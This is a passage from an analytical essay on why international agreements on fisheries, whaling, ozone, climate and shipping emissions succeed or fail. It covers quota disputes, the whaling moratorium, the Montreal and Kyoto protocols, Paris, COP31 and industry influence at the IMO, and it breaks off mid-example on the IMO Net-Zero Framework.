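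The other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which manages fishing on the high seas, have now acted against Russia. NEAFC can decide by majority, and in 2026 it capped Russia's mackerel catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes. Russia objected, and an objection exempts a member from a measure but does not oblige the others to help it fish. They barred their vessels from refuelling Russian boats or taking on their fish above the cap, and the EU has turned vessels away from its ports, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown*. In November the commission adopted a similar limit of 1,765 tonnes for 2027, again with penalties, as Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год* reports. Russia voted against it.

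It is too early to say whether the port bans will reduce Russia's catch, which was 84,526 tonnes in 2024. They show that states can still penalise a country that lodges an objection, but also that the coastal states find it easier to punish Russia than one another, although their own excess since 2010 has been much larger. In 2013 the EU did ban imports of Faroese herring and mackerel in a dispute over herring, and it lifted the ban a year later after the Faroe Islands accepted a lower herring quota. The EU has not imposed a similar ban in the dispute over mackerel.

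For 2027 ICES doubled its advice to 352,938 tonnes, because the stock was back above the danger level. In October 2026 the coastal states accepted this as the total catch, but Fishnews again reported no agreement on shares. The states have also asked ICES to test harvest rules for mackerel. Such a rule could settle arguments like the one over 174,357 and 299,010 tonnes, but it would not set Iceland's or Norway's share of the total.

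The bluefin fishery differed from the mackerel fishery in ways that had little to do with the wording of ICCAT's rules. ICCAT's members already had a table of national shares, so they could cut every country's catch in proportion. Most of the bluefin went to one foreign market, where papers could be required. The mackerel countries have no agreed shares to cut, and several process and sell the fish themselves.

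### Whaling quotas that the fleets could not fill

In 1946, whaling countries signed a convention that created the International Whaling Commission (IWC). They wanted to conserve whales and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". The Commission can change its catch limits by a three-quarters majority, but a member that objects within 90 days is exempt from the change.

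The Commission set a single limit for the Antarctic, where most whaling took place, in "blue whale units". One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, based on the oil they yielded. Whalers could therefore keep killing the rarest species as long as the total stayed within the limit. Countries had no individual shares of the limit until 1962, so each fleet raced to catch as much as it could before the limit was reached.

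The limit stayed at around 15,000 units through the 1950s, while scientists warned with growing urgency that it was too high. The Netherlands and Norway left for a time in 1959 over a quota dispute, and for two seasons there was no limit at all. When the Commission restored the limit of 15,000 units for 1962–63, the fleets could find only 11,306. The next year an expert committee called for drastic cuts and predicted that without them the fleets would catch about 14,000 fin whales. The Commission set a limit of 10,000 units, and the fleets caught 13,870 fin whales that season and about 2,300 two seasons later.

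Chayes and Chayes used the Commission as an example of full compliance with bad rules. But after the Soviet Union collapsed, its former whaling scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had killed almost 180,000 whales without reporting them, so compliance had not been full. Members argued for years about international observers and did not put any on the ships until 1972.

### The moratorium and the ways around it

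In the 1970s more countries without whaling fleets joined the Commission, many of them under pressure from voters who wanted to save the whales. In July 1982 the Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. This moratorium was supposed to be temporary, and the Commission promised to review it by 1990 and consider new limits. Hunts by indigenous communities continued under separate quotas.

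Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium on commercial whaling, so it did not bind them. Peru soon withdrew its objection. Japan withdrew its own after the United States threatened to reduce Japanese fishing in American waters, which was worth far more than whaling. Japan stopped commercial whaling by 1988 but had already begun to use another exemption. Article VIII of the convention lets any government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and says the carcasses should be processed. Japan decided how many whales its research required and sold the meat.

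| Step | Catch before | Catch after |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium takes effect, 1985–86 | More than 10,000 whales a year worldwide around 1980 | Fewer than 400 in 1990 |
| Japan moves to scientific permits, 1987 | 1,941 Antarctic minke whales in 1986–87 | 273 in 1987–88, rising to 853 in 2005–06 |
| Norway resumes commercial whaling under its objection, 1993 | 95 minke whales in 1992, for research | 226 in 1993, rising to 625 in 1998 |
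| World Court judgment, 2014 | 251 Antarctic minke whales in 2013–14 | None in 2014–15, then 333 a year |
| Japan leaves the Commission, 2019 | About 640 whales a year, over half in the Antarctic | About 270 to 310 a year in 2020–23, none in the Antarctic |

(The figures leave out indigenous hunts.)

Australia challenged Japan's Antarctic whaling programme at the International Court of Justice. In March 2014 the court ruled, by 12 votes to 4, that the programme's design was not reasonable for its stated aims, without considering whether Japan's motives were scientific. Japan had roughly doubled its target for minke whales without properly explaining why, and had hardly considered non-lethal methods. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from it, based on nine animals.

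Japan obeyed the order and cancelled the permits, but the judgment limited only one programme and could not remove Article VIII. A year and a half later, Japan started a new Antarctic programme with a smaller catch and announced that it would no longer accept the court's jurisdiction in disputes over living marine resources.

### A formula nobody used

The Commission's scientists spent years on a way to set safe quotas. Their Revised Management Procedure, completed in the early 1990s, needs only the history of catches and regular surveys of the whales. At its core is a simple rule:

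catch limit = 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P

P is the number of whales, D is that number as a fraction of the original population, and μ is how fast the stock can grow. If D is 0.54 or less, the limit is zero. If there are 100,000 whales, 74% of the original number, and μ is 0.02, the limit is 3 × 0.02 × (0.74 − 0.54) × 100,000, or 1,200 whales a year. Because none of the three values is known exactly, the procedure calculates the limit for a wide range of possible values and uses a limit slightly below the middle of the results. The scientists tested it in 100-year simulations with bad surveys and false catch records, and it still protected the whales.

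The Commission declined to adopt the procedure in 1993, and Philip Hammond, the chairman of its Scientific Committee, resigned in protest. The Commission accepted the procedure the next year but said that it would not set quotas until members had also agreed on inspection. Talks on inspection broke down in 2006.

Whaling countries see the 1982 ban on commercial whaling as a breach of the agreement they joined. The convention was written to regulate whaling, and it requires limits to be based on scientific findings and to take the industry's interests into account. The Scientific Committee had not recommended a blanket ban, and by the 1990s it had a formula for catch limits that allowed for gaps in its knowledge. In their view, members that had never hunted whales, or no longer did, had taken over the commission and changed its purpose.

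Opponents of whaling reply that the convention also speaks of safeguarding whales for future generations, and that nothing in it forbids a limit of zero. A formula protects whales only if whalers report their catches honestly, and the Soviet Union badly misreported its own. Opponents can now also point to Norway, which sets its own quotas with the Commission's formula but lowered the target from 72% of the original population to 60%, allowing larger catches. Many people in anti-whaling countries also think that killing whales is cruel no matter how many there are, and governments have a right to represent that view.

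Both sides have a reasonable reading of the treaty. The opponents demanded inspection, but that was only part of their concern, since several governments made clear that they would oppose commercial whaling under any rules. The opponents would have been more honest to admit this and try to amend the convention, though the whaling countries would have refused.

In 2010 the Commission's chairman proposed a compromise that would have allowed small commercial quotas for ten years and reduced the total catch, but it failed. In September 2018 members voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese plan to restore commercial quotas, and Japan announced in December that it would leave. It resumed commercial whaling in July 2019, but only in its own waters.

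### Did opting out keep members in?

Critics usually say that objection procedures let a country ignore any limit that matters. Defenders answer that without them the country might leave, or that nobody would have agreed to majority voting.

Norway, Japan and Iceland fit the defenders' case that the right to object keeps states in. Norway kept its objection to the moratorium and has stayed in the Commission, where it reports its catches and its scientists take part in the surveys. Japan gave up its objection under American pressure and eventually left. Iceland did not object in 1982, left in 1992, and came back in 2002 only with a reservation that worked like an objection. Three countries are a small sample, though, and Japan could hunt under scientific permits for three decades before it left.

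Keeping members in a regime is useful only if it changes what they do. Norway catches about as many whales as its market will take, and its quota has usually been well above its catch. Japan kills fewer whales now than it did as a member of the Commission, and it has stopped whaling in the Antarctic, where membership had given it a legal basis for hunting under Article VIII. Its exit probably helped the whales, although it hurt the Commission's standing.

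### What failed in each case

Fisheries bodies mostly fail because each country gains from taking more while the others share the loss, and because fish can move and upset any earlier agreement on how to divide the catch. Rules that let one member delay a limit or exempt itself make this worse. But majority voting would not have settled the mackerel dispute, because the coastal states had already agreed on the total catch and most of the fish were in their own waters. Enforcement made more of a difference. Bluefin catches fell to the limit once boats had observers, buyers demanded papers, and a trade ban was a serious possibility. Fishing interests probably pushed many governments towards higher quotas, but that alone does not amount to capture.

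Until the 1970s the Whaling Commission was made up of whaling countries, used a bad measure of the catch and had no independent observers. Until 1962 the fleets also had no national shares of the catch. Industry pressure was strong, but the Soviet fleet belonged to the state and cheated more than any other, so private lobbying cannot be the main cause. Whales also breed slowly, and the mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that even a single owner interested only in profit might therefore hunt them nearly to extinction and invest the money elsewhere.

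Since 1982 the Commission's failure has been one of legitimacy. Japan's whaling depended on subsidies and supplied a tiny share of the country's meat, yet Japan defied the majority for thirty years and then left. It acted partly on principle, but it also feared that a ban unsupported by science would set a precedent for tuna. Over the same period, the Commission has protected whales better than ever before. Some of the fall in catches would have happened anyway, because whaling was losing money and most countries had already given it up. But the moratorium ended most of the remaining whaling within a few years, including the hunting of some stocks that the Commission's own scientists might have allowed.

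## Why has the ozone agreement achieved more than the climate agreements?

A country that overfishes keeps the extra catch and shares the loss with everyone else. Ozone-destroying chemicals and greenhouse gases create the same temptation, since the polluter saves money while the whole world bears the damage. Yet governments have ended about 99% of the production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, while greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were close to their record level.

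### How the Montreal Protocol works

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and solvents. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would destroy the high-altitude ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol.

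Its first targets were modest, but members soon tightened them.

| Year | What members decided | New ratification needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Industrialised countries halve their use of CFCs by about 1999 | Yes, this was the original treaty |
| 1990 | They end it by 2000; a fund pays poorer countries to follow | Only for the fund and newly added chemicals |
| 1992 | They end it by 1996 | Only for newly added chemicals |
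| 2007 | All countries phase out HCFCs, a transitional substitute, about ten years sooner | No |
| 2016 | All countries cut HFCs, a later substitute that warms the climate | Yes |

Members can use an "adjustment" to bring forward the deadline for a chemical already on the list. They try to agree by consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes most of the richer and most of the poorer countries. The new deadline binds every member after six months, and no member can opt out, whereas many fisheries bodies let members opt out of their limits. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

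The treaty also restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Members may not trade CFCs with them or import their products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member is exempt if it can show that it follows the rules.

The ozone agreement gave poorer countries ten extra years to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, until 2010 for CFCs. It also has a Multilateral Fund that pays their additional cost of switching to substitutes. Richer countries have put more than $4 billion into the fund since 1991.

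Every country has joined the ozone treaty. The treaty's scientific panel estimated in 2022 that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In a NASA-led simulation where CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, about two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Guus Velders and colleagues calculated in 2007 that by 2010 the phase-out would be preventing five or six times as much warming pollution each year as the Kyoto Protocol's first targets were meant to.

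### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

The ozone treaty relies on governments to report their own production, and it has no inspectors. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues, who measure the air at remote stations, reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

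Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency then talked to Chinese makers of insulating foam, several of whom admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the global rise to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some producers. Global emissions in 2019 were about 18,000 tonnes below their 2014–17 average.

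Scientists working outside the treaty's procedures caught a violation that government reports had missed, but it took them more than five years. Nobody has identified the source of the rest of the rise.

### Kyoto's targets and its penalty

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 borrowed the ozone treaty's method of binding targets with deadlines, but none of its trade limits. It gave 37 industrialised countries individual targets that together required a cut of 5.2% from 1990 levels, averaged over 2008–12. Poorer countries, including China, had no targets. (Kyoto left emissions from international shipping to the UN's shipping agency.)

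Each country received one allowance for each tonne of emissions it was permitted, and a country that emitted more than its allowances covered could buy unused ones from another. It could also pay for emissions cuts in a developing country and count them as its own.

A country that still missed its target had to make up 1.3 times the excess in the next period. If it had allowances for 500 million tonnes and emitted 550 million, it would lose 65 million from its next allocation. It would also lose the right to sell allowances and have to submit a plan for catching up. Under the draft rules in the United Nations' *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), a ten-member enforcement branch would judge each case, by a three-quarters vote if it could not reach consensus, so no single government could block a ruling.

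But the penalty depended on the offending country accepting another target, which it was not obliged to do. The country could also negotiate a looser target to offset the penalty, or leave the agreement. Members never adopted the amendment that would have made the penalty legally binding.

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new limits or would seriously harm the American economy. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001.

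Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol but did little to meet its target of cutting emissions to 6% below the 1990 level. In 2010 its emissions were about 17% above that level. It gave notice in December 2011 that it would withdraw. The United Nations' notice *Canada* (2011) dates the exit to 15 December 2012, 16 days before Kyoto's first commitment period ended. Maclean's reported the environment minister's claim that leaving saved Canada $14 billion in penalties. Kyoto had no fines, so the figure is better understood as what Canada would have paid other countries for allowances.

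All the countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol complied with it. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, checked the final accounts of 36 countries. Nine of them, including Japan, Spain and Norway, emitted slightly more than their targets allowed and covered the difference through the protocol's trading rules. As a group, the 36 beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year.

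Most of that margin had nothing to do with climate policy. Russia and Ukraine had promised only to hold their emissions at 1990 levels, and the collapse of the Soviet economy had already cut emissions far below that. Shishlov and colleagues put this "hot air" at 2.2 billion tonnes a year, and found that generous rules for counting forests and land use added another 0.4 billion. They stress that neither factor alone explains compliance, but the two together slightly exceed the whole margin.

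Carbon Market Watch's *Doha decisions on the Kyoto surplus explained* (2013) describes how countries could also keep unused allowances for later. This surplus threatened to weaken the next round of targets too. At Doha in 2012, members limited how much of it others could buy and adopted an amendment creating a second period, for 2013–20. Japan and Russia took no new targets. The amendment came into force on 31 December 2020, the day the second period ended.

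### Did Kyoto lower emissions?

Perfect compliance does not show whether the targets were deep enough to change anything. Several early studies compared countries with and without targets and found that the targets had lowered carbon dioxide emissions by 7 to 10%.

Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, call that result spurious. Emissions in the countries with targets had been fairly flat before 1997, while emissions in other countries were rising. Assuming that both groups would otherwise have followed the same path makes this older difference look like an effect of the treaty.

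Their alternative, the synthetic control method, builds a separate comparison for each country:

effect = country's emissions − (w₁ × emissions in region 1 + w₂ × emissions in region 2 + …)

The weights w add up to 1, and a computer chooses them so that the mixture's emissions match the country's as closely as possible before the treaty. American states make useful comparisons because they are rich and never had Kyoto targets. Suppose that a mixture of 70% Ohio and 30% Oregon closely tracks German emissions until ratification. If the mixture's emissions then fall to 95% of their starting level and Germany's fall to 90%, the treaty's estimated effect is a cut of five percentage points.

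Almer and Winkler found no significant, lasting effect of the treaty in any of 15 Western countries, whether they dated it from its adoption, each country's ratification or its entry into force. Their method did pick up the fall in Polish emissions after communism collapsed, so it can detect a large change, but it may miss one as small as a 7% cut in a single country, which is hard to tell from ordinary ups and downs. The published version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, more cautiously reports "very little evidence" of an effect.

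Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a related method that combines the ratifying industrialised countries instead of testing each alone. Their emissions were about 7% lower than the method predicted they would have been without the treaty. Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026), in *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, put the reduction at about 9%, but their study is weaker evidence about the targets. It counts every country that ratified as committed, including China, which had no target, and it wrongly states that all countries ratified. It therefore mostly compares countries that joined early with those that joined late.

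A cut of a few per cent in the participants' emissions seems plausible, but it may have helped the climate less than that, because some production moved abroad. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, who had found one of the original reductions of about 7%, also found that the targets did not reduce the emissions caused by what people in those countries consumed, because emissions from imports offset the domestic cut.

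### Paris and self-chosen targets

Governments designed the Paris Agreement of 2015 to avoid the dispute over who should have targets. Each member sets its own target, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years that is supposed to go further than the last. The common goal is to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. Members must report their emissions and progress, and every five years they review how far their targets fall short of that goal. They are legally required to submit a target but not to meet it, and the agreement's compliance committee cannot punish anyone.

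Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, including China, India and the United States. President Trump took the United States out in November 2020, President Biden brought it back in three months later, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered the country to leave the 1992 convention on which both Kyoto and Paris are based.

Together, the pledges fall far short of the goal. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the two every year, and Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives its October 2026 projections for warming by the end of the century: 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their longer-term net-zero targets. UNEP now considers it too late to avoid passing 1.5°C. On its most ambitious remaining path, warming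 peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and then declines.

| | Cut by 2030, from 2025 levels | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Most ambitious remaining path | 18% | 45% |
| Pledges, fully carried out | 5–8% | 11–15% |

According to UNEP's summary, reposted as Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the pledges would leave 2035 emissions 16 billion tonnes above that path and 6 billion above a path to stay below 2°C. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. The 16-billion-tonne gap would be 25 billion if measured against the previous year's path, which assumed that deep cuts had started in 2020, so much of the apparent improvement comes from changing the assumed start date. The gap between pledges and policies also narrowed, largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge.

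### How much credit Paris deserves

In 2015, warming was projected to reach 3 to 3.5°C by the end of the century. UNEP argued in 2025 that the Paris Agreement had played a key role in lowering that projection, as Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports. Emissions growth has also slowed, from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

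Over the same years, solar panels became far cheaper, mainly because of German subsidies and Chinese manufacturing that began well before 2015. The pandemic cut emissions in 2020, and China's economy slowed. Some of the old forecasts were also too gloomy. The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in 2020 that the worst scenario in common use, often called "business as usual", had never been the most likely outcome.

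The projections also change for reasons unrelated to what countries do. The estimate based on pledges fell from 2.6–2.8°C in 2024 to 2.3–2.5°C in 2025, but PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) notes that 0.1°C of the drop came from changes in method. The estimate then rose to 2.6°C in 2026. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that one of the report's authors blamed the American withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions.

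UNEP has stronger evidence for its claim that national climate policies reduce emissions. Crediting the Paris Agreement with those reductions would also require showing that governments adopted the policies because of it. The agreement probably had some influence, since it gave governments a deadline and an audience, and many announced net-zero targets in the years that followed. Almost every country joined, so there is no comparison group for measuring how much influence it had.

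### The collapse at Antalya

The members' annual conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 ran two days over and ended without its main political statement. The Turkish and Australian chairs had proposed an "Antalya pact" that did not explicitly mention fossil fuels, although countries had agreed in Dubai in 2023 to move away from them. The EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports.

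Participants disagree about who was to blame for the failure of the final pact at COP31. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for an advocacy network that supports developing countries, say the EU threatened to walk out and that many poorer countries would have accepted the text despite its weak promises on money. Sources in the presidency told the Turkish press that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to wording on trade (Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). But in a separate negotiation on cutting emissions, Saudi Arabia and Russia objected, according to an Indian think tank quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

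Climate conferences decide by consensus because members have never agreed on a voting rule. Oil exporters have often used the need for consensus to weaken texts. At Antalya, governments that wanted stronger language used it to block a weak text. A vote might have produced a pact, but a pact without duties would have had little direct effect on emissions. Delegates did agree on 36 lesser items. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries signed a voluntary pledge to get 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports.

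### Was the ozone problem simply easier?

Some economists doubted early on that the Montreal Protocol had achieved much. Scott Barrett showed in a 1994 model that a treaty with many members could hold together without outside enforcement only if it improved little on what countries would do anyway. He suggested that Montreal might be such a case. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler tested the idea in 1997 on 61 countries. Between 1986 and 1989, many had cut their CFC emissions further than the treaty yet required, and richer countries had cut more, as one would expect if each was acting in its own interest. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that the treaty might be more a symbol than a real case of cooperation.

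The incentives for rich countries fit this account. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancers over more than a century. Acting alone would still have been worth about $1.4 trillion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later compared these figures with an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. These totals depend heavily on how one values lives and the distant future, and the Kyoto estimate is old, but the contrast is too large for different valuations to remove.

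Murdoch and Sandler's data end in 1989, however, before the total phase-out, the fund or most of the trade limits. The treaty may also have contributed to the early cuts, since companies that knew stricter limits were coming had reason to start in 1987. The later history is hard to explain as something countries would have done without the treaty. China and India, where CFC use was growing fast, refused to join until members created the fund, and joined in 1991 and 1992. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, before the ban on products from non-members took effect. When Russia missed its 1996 deadline, members restricted its exports and helped pay to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs in 2000. Some Chinese foam makers returned to CFC-11 in the 2010s because it still saved them money.

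Barrett also changed his emphasis in later work, arguing that the trade limits transformed the problem because, once enough countries had joined, staying out cost more than joining. Members rarely had to carry out their threat to restrict trade.

Even the cheap substitutes were partly a result of the rules. For many purposes no substitute existed in 1987, although Infobae describes the replacement technology as ready to use. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had stopped most of its research on substitutes in the early 1980s because nobody would pay more for them. In 1986 it said it could have some within about five years if regulation created a market, and the treaty then guaranteed that market.

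Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, helps show how much of the Montreal Protocol's success came from the treaty's design and how much from the nature of the problem. The protocol bans it too, but strawberry growers had no equally good substitute, and the United States kept obtaining exemptions for them for about a decade after the 2005 deadline. Use still fell greatly, but the same rules worked more slowly on this harder problem.

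Both the climate and ozone agreements have covered HFCs, which warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer. The Kyoto Protocol included them, but global emissions kept rising. In 2016 members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut HFCs by 80–85% over the following decades. More than 160 have ratified that agreement, including China, India and the United States, whose Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27. So governments can agree on deep cuts in a greenhouse gas if they have the Montreal Protocol's fund, the prospect of trade limits and a schedule for every country. But the same chemical companies were again ready to sell the replacements, and HFCs are a small part of the economy.

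Cutting carbon dioxide is a much larger task than phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and a ban on trade in goods made with them would stop most trade. The ozone fund has needed a few billion dollars over 35 years, while rich countries promised in 2024 to raise $300 billion a year for climate action in poorer countries, which called this far too little. Governments can still borrow some of the ozone agreement's design. Since January 2026 the EU has charged importers of steel, cement and a few other products for the carbon emitted in making them. Turkey passed a law for its own carbon market in 2025, partly to spare its exporters this charge. Many developing countries resent the charge as protectionism, and it was among their complaints at Antalya.

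### Diagnosis, and the part played by lobbying

Montreal achieved more mainly because of the structure of the ozone problem. A few companies made CFCs and could profit from replacing them, and rich countries stood to gain from acting even if they acted alone. The treaty's design explains much of the rest. Without its fund and trade limits, Montreal would probably have become a treaty among rich countries while production grew elsewhere. Kyoto shows what happens without such measures. Its penalty did not apply to countries that stayed out or left, and its trading rules gave countries credit for emissions that had fallen because their economies collapsed. Paris solved the membership problem by letting each country decide how deeply to cut its own emissions.

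Fossil-fuel companies made matters worse. Exxon's own scientists forecast global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly questioned the science for decades. From 1989 the Global Climate Coalition, which represented oil, coal, car and other companies, campaigned against binding targets. The State Department planned to tell the coalition at a meeting in June 2001 that Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of its input, according to the department's notes for the meeting. This is stronger evidence of influence than exists for most accusations of capture. It does not show that the industry decided the matter, because trade unions and both parties supported the Senate's objection to exempting China from binding targets. Nor does it show that companies captured the UN talks, where some of the firmest opponents of limits have been states that own their oil.

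CFC makers lobbied too. Until 1986, DuPont and its allies questioned the science and warned of ruinous costs. They gave up sooner largely because they had other products to sell, while oil companies and oil-exporting states have had much less to switch to.

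## Does the shipping industry control the International Maritime Organization?

The Kyoto Protocol told industrialised countries to limit shipping emissions through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that writes safety and pollution rules for merchant ships. Nearly thirty years later, the IMO has efficiency standards and ambitious targets, but it does not charge ships for their emissions. *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017), a report by the British think tank InfluenceMap, blamed shipowners, saying they had captured the agency.

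### Flags, tonnage and money

The owner of a merchant ship registers it in a country, and the ship flies that country's flag. That country, called the flag state, must certify the ship and enforce IMO rules on it wherever it sails. Most flag states leave the technical checks to classification societies, private bodies that also sell services to shipowners.

Some countries, such as Panama and Liberia, run open registries, which register foreign-owned ships for a fee. Owners can switch from one registry to another, so registries compete on tax and sometimes on how lightly they enforce the rules. According to Transparency International (2018), an anti-corruption group, five open registries (Liberia, Malta, Panama, the Marshall Islands and the Bahamas) held 52% of the world's fleet.

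Competition between flags does not always lower standards, because countries can inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain substandard ones. Owners who use a flag with a poor record therefore lose time. All five registries do well in the International Chamber of Shipping's table of flag performance, described in MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). The chamber is the main shipowners' association, but its table draws on port inspections.

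Tonnage gives the registries power over new treaties, which usually take effect only once enough states with enough of the world's fleet have ratified them. The 2004 treaty on ballast water needed 30 states with 35% of world tonnage. It had more than enough states years before it had the tonnage, and it took effect only in 2017. Amendments to the main pollution treaty, MARPOL, are easier to bring into force, because once members adopt one, it takes effect automatically unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, object.

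Budget shares also depend mainly on tonnage. Transparency International found that ten states paid 64% of members' contributions in 2016, led by Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands. Shipowners choose where to register their ships, so they indirectly decide which states pay, and a registry that supports rules they oppose could lose ships and fees. But each member has one vote regardless of what it pays, and the largest contributors are not the most active. Psaraftis and Kontovas found in *Influence and transparency at the IMO* that the United States, Japan, Germany, Norway and the association of classification societies had submitted the most papers to the agency since 2010.

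### Company staff on national delegations

Governments can put anyone they like on their delegations. At a meeting of the IMO's environment committee in July 2017, eight of the Marshall Islands' 12 delegates worked for the private company that manages its ship registry, according to Transparency International. Brazil brought five advisers from Vale, a mining company with large shipping interests. InfluenceMap calculated that 31% of the countries at the meeting had business representatives in their delegations. *Dozens of oil & industry lobbyists attended secretive shipping emissions talks*, from Climate Home News, counted ten lobbyists from oil and gas companies and more than 50 shipping employees at closed climate talks in 2023. Switzerland's only delegate was a vice-president of the shipping line MSC.

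Such counts show that the industry has access. Company staff on a delegation can follow closed discussions, and the government may let them speak in its name. An employer with staff on several delegations can also look like several independent voices. Psaraftis and Kontovas found that the classification society DNV GL had ten people at an April 2018 meeting, spread across the delegations of Germany, Norway and the classification societies' association.

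The delegate counts do not show that companies decide what governments want. Four of Denmark's 24 delegates in April 2018 came from Maersk, a shipping company that InfluenceMap itself credits with supporting climate action. The Marshall Islands is a better counterexample, because its government can evidently overrule its contractor when it cares enough. Its foreign minister went to the IMO in 2015 to ask for a climate target for shipping, and in 2021 the country joined the Solomon Islands in proposing a levy of $100 per tonne of emissions.

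The IMO's rules make it hard to get better evidence of capture, such as drafts or instructions to delegates. Transparency International reported that journalists could not name speakers in open sessions without their consent, that official reports usually left out who argued what, and that campaign groups with observer status risked expulsion if they criticised the agency. The climate working groups, where much of the bargaining happens, were closed to the press. A Climate Home News reporter says coverage of the industry's influence led to a two-year ban from the IMO.

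Psaraftis and Kontovas found no proof that the shipping industry was deliberately stalling climate rules, but they concede that intent is nearly impossible to prove. Because so few records are public, their result is only weak evidence that the industry wasn't stalling.

In 2018 Australia and eleven other members proposed more public access and a review of the industry's role. The IMO's governing council then let members and observers publish their own papers before meetings, and set up a working group on reform. But the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that opposed even discussing industry bodies there. In 2021 members agreed to enlarge the council from 40 seats to 52, which does not address conflicts of interest. Psaraftis and Kontovas proposed making delegates disclose their employers and stopping companies from sending staff to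 more than one delegation, but they expected members to reject most of their proposals as too radical.

### From Kyoto to the Net-Zero Framework

In 2011 the IMO voted to adopt its first binding climate measures, efficiency rules for ships, over fierce resistance from China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. Members were also considering eleven proposals for a fuel levy, emissions trading or something similar, but gave up on them in 2013. Developing countries objected that charging every ship alike would violate the Kyoto Protocol's principle that rich countries should do more. According to InfluenceMap, the main shipowners' associations were also resisting binding climate rules in those years. Either group's opposition might have been enough to cause the delay.

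In 2018 the organization's members agreed to cut shipping's emissions by at least 50% from their 2008 level by 2050. In 2023 they raised the goal to net zero "by or around" 2050, with cuts of at least 20% by 2030 and 70% by 2040.

The Net-Zero Framework was supposed to make ships meet these goals. It would cover ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85% of the sector's emissions (PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026)). Each ship would have to cut the greenhouse gases emitted per unit of energy in its fuel, including emissions from producing the fuel. The draft sets an easier and a stricter target for each year from 2028. A ship that missed either target would have to buy "remedial units", at $100 a tonne for emissions between the two targets and $380 a tonne for emissions above the easier one. The money would go into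 a fund that rewards cleaner fuels and helps developing countries.

Suppose a ship's fuel emits 93.3 kilograms per gigajoule, the 2008 average that the draft uses as its baseline. The targets for 2028 are 4% and 17% below this, or 89.6 and 77.4 kilograms. For each gigajoule, the ship would pay $1.42 on the 3.7 kilograms above the easier target and $1.21 on the 12.1 kilograms between the targets, or $2.63 altogether. Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026) gives prices for Singapore in October 2026:

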